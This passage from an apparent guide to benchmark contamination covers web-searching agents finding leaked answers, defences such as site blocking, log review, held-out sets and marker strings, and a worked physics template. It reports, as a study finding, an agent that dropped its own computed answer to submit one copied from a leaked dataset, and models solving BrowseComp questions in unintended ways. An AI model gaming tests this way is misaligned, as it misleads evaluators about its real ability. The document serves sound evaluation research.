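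The 2023 procedure could give almost the same score to very different models. If the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and each question gets fifteen independent attempts, a model that can solve 60% of the questions scores 99.8%, and one that can solve only 30% scores 99.7%. The perfect score was therefore very weak evidence about GPT-4's ability, even if a later model would answer every question correctly.

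The committee's report also cites a 2025 survey by MIT's student newspaper in which more than half of undergraduates said they used language models to complete coursework. Marks on recent take-home assignments may therefore partly reflect the models' work, so supervised exams are a better source of student scores to compare with a model's.

### When the model can search the web

Many current models can search the web while they work. A deep research agent, for example, runs a series of searches, reads some of the pages and then writes an answer. If the solution to a test question is online, the agent may find and copy it.

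In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) checked the logs of three agents from the search company Perplexity to see how often they found copies of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The agents found copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 2% to 4% of those in GPQA and about 1% of those in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. In one case, an agent calculated its own answer, saw a different one in the dataset and submitted the dataset's answer.

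An agent may find copies more often for certain kinds of question, so its accuracy on those questions isn't directly comparable with its accuracy on the others. On GPQA, the agents did no better when they had found a copy. Han and colleagues therefore ran a much better test, blocking Hugging Face and rerunning the same questions. Accuracy fell by roughly 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, accuracy on a whole benchmark would fall by only about half a point, because so few questions were involved.

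Agents can also find answers outside Hugging Face. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the PhysUniBench team) checked everything that the agent Tongyi DeepResearch read while answering questions from six medical benchmarks. A judge model decided whether each page revealed the answer. The percentages in the third column were calculated from the published counts.

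| Benchmark | Questions | Agent found the answer | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

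Most of the gain from search seems legitimate. On MedXpertQA, search raised the score by 12 points, even though the agent's searches returned the answers to fewer than 1% of the questions.

MedMCQA has a more serious leak. Its questions come from medical entrance exams, which many websites reproduce. The agent scored about 95% on the questions whose answers it found and 85% on the others. If the two groups were equally hard, finding the answers added about 2.4 points to the overall score. If the agent would have scored the same on the first group without finding the answers as it did without search, finding them added about 5.4 points. Either way, the leaked answers account for less than half of the 15-point gain from search.

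Wang and colleagues report that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. That estimate is probably too high. It matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 where its searches returned no benchmark-related sites (20.8%), but those 77 may have been harder. The agent found leaked answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most two points unless the judge missed other leaks.

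A high leak rate can also have little effect on the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 97% without search, which left little room for improvement, and 99% with search.

The kind of sites an agent searches can matter more than how many it can reach. Valyu, an agent that seems to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no MedQA answers, but its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. An agent that favors reputable educational sites could likewise find answers to coursework questions, since those sites include the course pages the questions came from.

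No one appears to have published leak rates for a coursework benchmark. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* provides the nearest evidence, from a web search using only the first 150 characters of each MMLU question. The correct answer appeared in the results for 25.3% of the questions. A stricter test also required part of the question to appear. By that test, the rate was highest in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, at 18.1%, among the four subject groups.

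Rewording a problem makes the original harder to find, but an agent can run many searches. For the capacitor problem, it might search for RC circuit exercises with solutions, open the lecturer's sheet and identify the problem by its component values.

### Preventing and detecting lookups

The simplest safeguard is to turn off search. This suits most coursework benchmarks, which are meant to test whether a model can solve the problems itself. But the score then no longer describes the model as people use it, so an evaluator may want to report results with and without search. If searching never made the model's answers worse, the difference between the two scores is an upper limit on how much looking up answers helped.

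An evaluator who wants to keep web search available can block particular sites. For QuantumBench, these would include at least GitHub and the source pages recorded in its data. Like filtering training data, this misses copies on other sites. Blocking all of MIT OpenCourseWare would also remove lecture notes that a model could legitimately consult.

Another option is to hide pages published after the benchmark. Han and colleagues set the cutoff one day before each benchmark's release, which lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. This suggests that newer pages had been helping, although some of that help may have been legitimate. A cutoff protects coursework questions poorly, because the lecturer's solutions were usually online long before anyone built the benchmark.

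Date filters can also fail to remove newer pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested them in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using forecasting questions about events that had already happened. With the filters on, searches still returned pages that directly revealed the outcome for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same fixed collection of documents instead of the open web. The evaluator can then search the collection for solutions before the test, and the pages won't change between one model's run and the next. But the test will then measure how well agents use that collection, which may be easier to search than the real web.

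None of these methods is complete, so evaluators should also review the logs of what the model read. *Agent2World* (2025), which describes a system that writes simulated environments as code, includes such a check. For each task, a program looked for any sequence of ten tokens shared between the reference solution and everything the system's search agent had retrieved. It found none in the 50 tasks of two benchmarks. This check works for long programs but not for a reference answer as short as "184 ms", so for coursework the program should also search for the wording of the original problem and the instructor's working.

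Commercial research agents often provide a summary and a list of the pages they visited instead of full logs. The evaluator then has to open and check those pages, which may have changed since the test.

When a review finds a leak, the evaluator should block the source and run the question again. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, after finding 11 questions that the model had solved in unintended ways. With the leaks blocked, the model still solved eight, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also reran 11 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved five. Marking all 22 answers wrong would have penalised the models for 13 questions that they could solve without the leaks.

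## Keeping a benchmark usable after its source is public

Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, advise evaluators to avoid test questions that appear online with their solutions. That rule would probably exclude QuantumBench and CFE-Bench. A designer who still wants to use such material, or to keep a new benchmark uncontaminated after releasing it, can choose from several partial protections.

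| Protection | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished teaching problems | Training on public copies | Students' copies, and everything after release | A partner with a private collection | The provider's account of the source |
| Newly written problems | Finding an existing solution | Familiar methods, and everything after release | Time to write and check | Review procedures, no leakage test |
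| Rewording | Some word-for-word recall | Recall of the answer | Accidental changes of meaning | Controlled tests with small, uneven gains |
| New numbers from a template | Recall of the old answer | Recall of the method | A general solution and a safe range of values | An experiment on competition problems |
| Removal from a training corpus | Exact copies in that corpus | Earlier training, reworded copies | Control of the corpus | A text search after the removal |
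| Held-out set | Copies of the items | The public source pages | Outsiders can't check the items | Depends on the holder |
| Access by agreement | Automatic crawling | Reposting by users | Administration | Mostly argument |
| Encrypted file | Automatic crawling | Reposting by users | Slight inconvenience | Mostly argument |
| Marker string | Training by developers who filter for it | Unmarked copies, the source pages | Almost nothing | At least one marked benchmark leaked |
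| Dated editions | Training before the release date | Reused questions, later training | New problems every term | Comparisons too small to settle it |
| Stored model states | Ordinary training on text | Recovery of the text, the source pages | Storage and translation between models | A proposal based on related work |

### Problems that were never online

U-MATH's problems come from Gradarius, a platform that hosts mathematics courses for American universities. Chernyshev and colleagues started with tens of thousands of problems from its active courses. They dropped multiple-choice questions, problems that allowed a calculator, and those with solutions shorter than 100 characters. They then tested five small language models on the rest and kept the problems that were hardest for the models, including 150 text problems in each of six subjects. The final 1,100 also include 200 problems with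 images. Teachers from the Stevens Institute of Technology reviewed the selection and classed only 4.3% of it as school-level.

Chernyshev and colleagues concluded that the problems could not have leaked to the models of the time, because nobody had published them. This is a good reason to trust the first results, but students could have pasted the problems into a chatbot, and standard calculus exercises probably have near-duplicates online.

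The researchers then released all 1,100 problems with their solutions, so any model trained since then may have seen them. The best score on the text problems later rose from 63% to 93.1%, but we can't tell from those figures how much of the rise came from exposure rather than better models. Gradarius could investigate by running the same five small models on problems from newer courses and choosing problems whose success rates match those of the originals. If current models did much worse on the new set, exposure would be a likely reason.

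A class can also write new problems as part of its coursework. *HARDMath2*, by Roggeveen, Wang and colleagues, describes 211 problems from a graduate applied mathematics course at Harvard. Every week, each student had to write at least one problem that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash got wrong. Many of the equations in this course have no exact solution, so students derive approximate formulas. Each student also submitted a program that compared the formula with a numerical solution. Classmates checked the work, and in the oral final exam students answered questions about a problem they had written.

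The numerical check is valuable because writing questions until a model fails tends to collect defective ones, and a formula that disagrees with the numerical solution is easy to spot. But the check doesn't test the wording, and some early drafts asked for an expansion without saying how many terms to give.

HARDMath2's automatic grader can also reject a valid approximation. It substitutes a random value between one and two for each variable and compares the results. In the earlier block-and-puck problem, the two approximate formulas agree only when the puck is much lighter than the block, so the grader would count them as different answers.

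HARDMath2 was partly exposed even before its release, because some questions were adapted from a standard textbook and students sent their drafts to commercial models while writing them. Jacovi and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that a company will train on any question it receives unless the company promises not to. The dataset is now public as well.

For QuestBench, a benchmark for agents that search the web, 85 students at Peking University wrote 256 questions on law, history, literature and other subjects. According to *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026), each question had to have one verifiable answer, and its author had to make sure that no ready-made solution was online for an agent to find during the test. Pairs of reviewers then checked each question's answer and grading criteria and looked for shortcuts. They removed questions with wrong answers or shortcuts,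 and sent those with unclear criteria back for revision and another full review.

Thirteen systems passed 16.85% of the questions on average, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed 57.58%. These scores show that the questions were hard, but not that the shortcut checks worked. The dataset is now on Hugging Face, where an agent may find the questions it is trying to answer. Anyone running the benchmark later would have to block that page and repeat the reviewers' searches.

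### Rewriting a published problem

Rewording is cheap, and Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested how well it works. They applied 20 ways of changing questions to five benchmarks, using ten models of 3 to 34 billion parameters. They deliberately trained each model on the original questions and compared it with its clean version. Let $M$ be the clean model, $M^D$ the same model after training on the original benchmark $D$, and $D'$ the changed benchmark. $R$ is the list of right and wrong marks, and $H$ is the share of questions on which two such lists differ. Then

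$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - H\big(R(M,D),\,R(M,D')\big)$$

$$\text{resistance} = 1 - H\big(R(M,D'),\,R(M^D,D')\big)$$

Fidelity is high if the clean model gets the same questions right before and after the change. Resistance is high if training on the original questions has little effect on results for the changed ones. The table gives averages for MMLU. In the mild case, the researchers mixed the benchmark with 20,000 other examples and trained on the mixture once. In the intensive case, they trained on the benchmark alone three times.

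| Change to MMLU | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| Six changes combined | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New question requiring analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

Replacing words with synonyms made almost no difference. Combining six changes helped a little, but it changed which questions the clean model could answer. None of the methods meant to preserve the meaning significantly improved resistance to contamination on all the benchmarks.

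Whether translating a benchmark reduces the effect of contamination depends on the kind of question. Translating MMLU into Chinese did not reduce the effect of having trained on the English questions, which adds to the doubts about QuantumBench's Japanese test. On RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and places, translation raised resistance from 0.709 to 0.966 after mild contamination.

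Rewriting can also make the answer key wrong. One question asked at what age a person can vote, and the rewritten version specified the United States, which made the original answer incorrect. New questions that require analysis resist contamination much better, but a language model wrote their answers, and Sun and colleagues found mistakes in some of them.

In physics, a safer approach is to change the calculation and have an expert solve it again. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 research problems. Contributors made many of them by changing the parameters of a calculation in one of their own papers. One paper had studied a black string, a relative of a black hole, in five-dimensional spacetime, and the new problem uses four dimensions. An original author needed about a day to solve the new version. Changed textbook problems should usually take less time,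 but they also need a new solution, which no class has tested.

GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of the problems with web access and 92% without it. Most other agents also did only slightly worse without web access. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the models have memorised much of the literature.

Although experts wrote these problems, two prompts did not fully specify their conventions. The researchers discovered this after the final runs and had to accept more than one answer. They had asked contributors to delay publishing their solutions, but one solution appeared after the experiments.

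### A worked template

A template leaves some of a problem's numbers open so that a program can generate new versions. Jacovi and colleagues suggest drawing one set of numbers for each round of testing, giving every model the same version, and then retiring that version. They report no measurements and acknowledge that templates take considerable effort and suit only some tasks. UGMathBench shows that a university homework system can supply thousands of such versions.

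A problem from Purcell's textbook *Electricity and Magnetism* makes a good example. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *StudyBench*, print it with its solution. (They are not the Illinois team that tested models on course assignments.) A point charge $q$ sits at the tip of a hollow cone with slant height $L$, half-angle $\theta$ and surface charge density $\sigma$. If the top half of the cone is removed, what is the force on the charge, and at what angle is it greatest? The published answers are

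$$F = \frac{q\sigma \ln 2}{4\varepsilon_0}\sin 2\theta, \qquad \theta = 45^\circ$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the electric constant. The obvious template would change $q$, $\sigma$ and $L$, but the force is always greatest at 45°, so a model could still give the published angle. The force doesn't depend on $L$ at all. "Top half" is also ambiguous. The solution removes half the slant height, but removing half the surface area would halve the force.

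A better template changes how much of the cone is missing and asks for the angle:

> A hollow cone has slant height L and a uniform surface charge density σ. The part within a slant distance kL of the tip is missing, and a point charge q sits where the tip would be. The force on q has magnitude F. What is the angle between the cone's axis and its side?

To solve it, divide the remaining surface into thin rings. The ring at slant distance $x$ has area $2\pi x \sin\theta\,dx$, and by symmetry only the force along the axis remains:

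$$F = \int_{kL}^{L} \frac{|q\sigma|}{4\pi\varepsilon_0 x^2}\,2\pi x \sin\theta\cos\theta\,dx = \frac{|q\sigma|}{4\varepsilon_0}\,\ln\frac{1}{k}\,\sin 2\theta$$

The angle therefore satisfies

$$\sin 2\theta = s, \qquad s = \frac{4\varepsilon_0 F}{|q\sigma|\ln(1/k)}$$

With $q = 3$ nC, $\sigma = 5$ µC/m², $k = \tfrac{1}{4}$ and $F = 0.4$ mN, $s$ is about 0.681. Both 21.5° and 68.5° are correct, so the template as written does not have a unique answer. All the cases for angles strictly between 0° and 90° are listed below.

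| Parameter values | Possible angles | What the designer should do |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ between 0 and 1 | Two, which add up to 90° | Ask for the angle below 45° |
| $s = 1$ | Only 45° | Exclude, because it is the published angle |
| $s$ above 1 | None | Exclude |
| $F = 0$, with charge on both objects and $k$ between 0 and 1 | None | Exclude |
| $q = 0$, $\sigma = 0$ or $k = 1$ | Every angle if $F = 0$, otherwise none | Exclude |
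| $k = 0$, with charge on both objects | None, because the force is infinite | Exclude |

Before using the template, a second person should derive the formula independently and compare it with a numerical integration for several sets of values. The program that draws the numbers must reject the excluded cases and values of $s$ close to 1, where rounding $s$ changes the angle too much. If $s$ falls from 0.999 to 0.998, for example, the angle changes from 43.7° to 43.2°. The same change near $s = 0.681$ moves the angle by only 0.04°. Keeping $s$ between 0.1 and 0.9 would avoid the problem.

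The designer should also check that different draws give different answers after rounding, and that the grader accepts 21.5° and rejects 68.5°. A physicist who hasn't seen the solution should then solve a few versions from the text alone, including some near the ends of the range. Trying several versions on students or an older model would show whether some are harder than others.

This template stops a model from recalling "45°", but the model may still know the integral from Purcell's solution. The template also may not help lecturers who want to reuse their problems, because students can answer every version if the designer publishes the general solution. The designer protects lecturers better by keeping that solution private and releasing only one set of numbers each round.

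### Removing problems from a known training corpus

StudyBench measures how much a model can learn from eleven physics textbooks. Chen and colleagues therefore control the text that the model studies, and they remove the test problems from it. Of the 178 test problems, 88 come from the textbooks and 90 from physics and astronomy olympiads.

The researchers replaced the statement of each of the 88 textbook problems with a one-line marker and removed the solution, which was often in a different file. One book printed all the answers to a chapter in a single paragraph, so they had to cut individual parts out of it. Finally, a program searched the whole corpus for 40-character sequences from the removed problems and solutions, and found none.

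This is good evidence that the supplied text contains no exact copies. The search could still miss a reworded problem. Nearby worked examples may also use the same method, but StudyBench is meant to measure learning from those examples. Because the textbooks are under copyright, the researchers released the extracted exercises and their scripts but not the full corpus, so outsiders have to repeat much of the work to check the result.

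Removing problems from the textbooks can't undo a model's earlier training. Chen and colleagues try to deal with this by keeping only problems that Qwen3-8B failed on all eight attempts, plus 15 that it solved once. But a model can fail a problem it has trained on, and Qwen's failures don't show what Claude Opus 4.7, another model in the study, has seen. Removing problems from the textbooks suits experiments in which researchers control the training, but a designer who tests a finished commercial model can't do it.

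### Choosing a release policy

A held-out set protects the items only while they stay private. Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types and argue that holding items out prevents only one, the leak of the items themselves. They give the example of a private genomics test written from published case reports. A model trained on those reports can learn the answers without seeing the questions, and the same is true of questions written from public problem sheets.

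Private sets also make errors harder to find. Ansari and colleagues repaired 29 of CMT-Benchmark's 50 problems, which required reading them. Users must trust the holder to write sound questions, grade fairly and give no developer early access. The holder can ease some of these worries by publishing sample items and letting outside experts inspect the rest under an agreement. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if the file does, would also show whether anyone had altered the questions between tests.

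Testing a model can expose a private question set. Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that companies often can't share a proprietary model's weights with an outside evaluator, but if they offer online access instead, the questions reach their servers. Jacovi and colleagues recommend not testing such models until the company agrees to exclude the questions from training. This protects the questions, but the benchmark may have no results for the models people most want to compare.

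Another option is to publish the questions and hide the answers. This is weak protection for coursework, because the instructor's solution may be online and a strong model can often answer the questions itself. Developers may also avoid the official scoring system. In a sample of five datasets with such systems, Jacovi and colleagues found an average of 4.2 models per dataset whose developers had tested them on the development questions instead of submitting results.

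*L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models help design language lessons. It has 1,000 public tasks, and the team plans to keep back a private subset with the same mix of tasks for later contamination checks. Outsiders can inspect the public tasks, and a gap between a model's scores on the public and private tasks would be a warning of contamination. The private subset must be large enough to detect a useful difference, and model developers can still learn from it if they receive it during testing.

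Access by agreement requires users to accept conditions before downloading the file. This stops most automatic crawlers, but anyone with access can repost the questions. Encryption offers similar protection. Jacovi and colleagues suggest a password-protected archive with the password published beside it, which people can open easily but crawlers will usually skip. Compression without a password isn't enough, because some crawlers unpack archives automatically.

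Jacovi and colleagues also recommend a licence that forbids adaptations, to discourage people from reposting the decrypted text. QuantumBench could not use one because its sources have a share-alike licence. Encryption protects only the copy in the file. The U-MATH paper prints a complete problem and its solution, which a crawler can collect.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), which scores medical benchmarks against a checklist, gives a benchmark full marks on contamination if its designers clearly describe measures such as encryption, restricted access or marker strings. This encourages good practice, but a high mark doesn't show that the precautions worked.

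A marker string is a long random code that designers put in every benchmark file. *BetterBench* (2024), another guide to benchmark quality, describes two uses for it. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any file that contains it, and benchmark designers can check whether a model has learned it. The first use depends on developers cooperating, and both depend on people keeping the code when they copy the questions.

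Every task in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, includes a marker, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). OpenAI still found in 2023 that BIG-bench was too compromised to use. The markers may have kept it out of other developers' data, but they weren't enough.

A marker in the benchmark also doesn't keep the original course page out of training data. If a designer adds one to the file containing the capacitor item, a developer who filters for the marker will remove that file but keep the lecturer's problem sheet, which doesn't contain it. A model trained on the sheet may know the answer but be unable to reproduce the marker, so a test for the marker would wrongly suggest that the model hadn't seen the item. The lecturer could add the marker to the course page, but older copies would still lack it, and developers who filter for it might also discard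 the lecture notes on the same page.

Dated editions would follow the teaching calendar. An evaluator could test models soon after students sit an exam, before the lecturer posts the solutions, and publish the questions once the lecturer no longer needs them. Delaying publication suits lecturers who want to reuse problems, but reused questions may already have leaked, so the evaluator must check each exam against earlier ones.

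A single exam is usually too small for a new edition of a benchmark. The machine-learning finals described earlier have about 63 parts each, which gives a margin of error of at least 11 points at a score of 70%, so an edition would need exams from many courses. Al-Lawati and colleagues note that new editions also make it harder to compare models over time. Including the same private questions in each edition would help separate changes in the exams from changes in the models, as long as those questions don't leak.

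### Releasing model states instead of text

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a more radical solution, a benchmark that models can answer but developers cannot use as ordinary training text. It relies on how transformers, the usual type of language model, process a question. Each layer computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token and stores them in a cache. To start writing an answer, the model needs only this cache and the last token's state just before the final layer.

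The designer would run each question through a chosen "anchor" model and publish these numbers instead of the words. For a question of $t$ tokens and a model with $L$ layers, the published item is

$$\left(\{K^{(l)}_{1:t},\,V^{(l)}_{1:t}\}_{l=1}^{L},\; h^{(L-1)}_t,\; Y\right)$$

where $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values, $h$ is the last token's state and $Y$ is the reference answer in plain text. Ordinary training starts from the words, so a program that gathers text for pretraining would find nothing useful in the question.

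Other models use different internal numbers, so evaluators would need to translate the cache. As a near-term solution, Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest calculating a mapping from the anchor model to each new one. In the longer term, models could represent a question by its similarity to a shared set of 100 to 500 examples. Earlier research on connecting parts of different networks suggests some translation is possible, but errors could build up over a long answer.

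The protection is probably weaker against someone determined to get around it. If a model can answer a question from the cache as well as from the words, it can probably also follow an added instruction to write the question out. A developer could also train on the test, though not through ordinary pretraining, by running the model from the cache, comparing its output with the public reference answer and adjusting the model accordingly.

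Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have recovered text from such caches, although less successfully with newer designs. To make this harder, they suggest adding noise, scrambling the numbers or keeping the anchor model private. If the anchor model were private, people would again have to trust whoever holds it.

The files are also large. For Llama 2 7B, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 50 GB. Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate that compression could reduce this to 350 MB by keeping 0.7% of the cache, with a small effect on performance. Designers would need to test compression separately on coursework, because losing the difference between 20 µF and 30 µF changes the answer. Readers also could not check the questions for ambiguity, so the designers would need to let outside experts compare the original text with the released version.

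The proposal is a position paper that relies mainly on related experiments. A useful first test would be to convert an existing coursework benchmark, check that models score about the same on both versions, and then invite researchers to recover the questions. Even if nobody succeeded, the original problem sheets would still be online as ordinary text.
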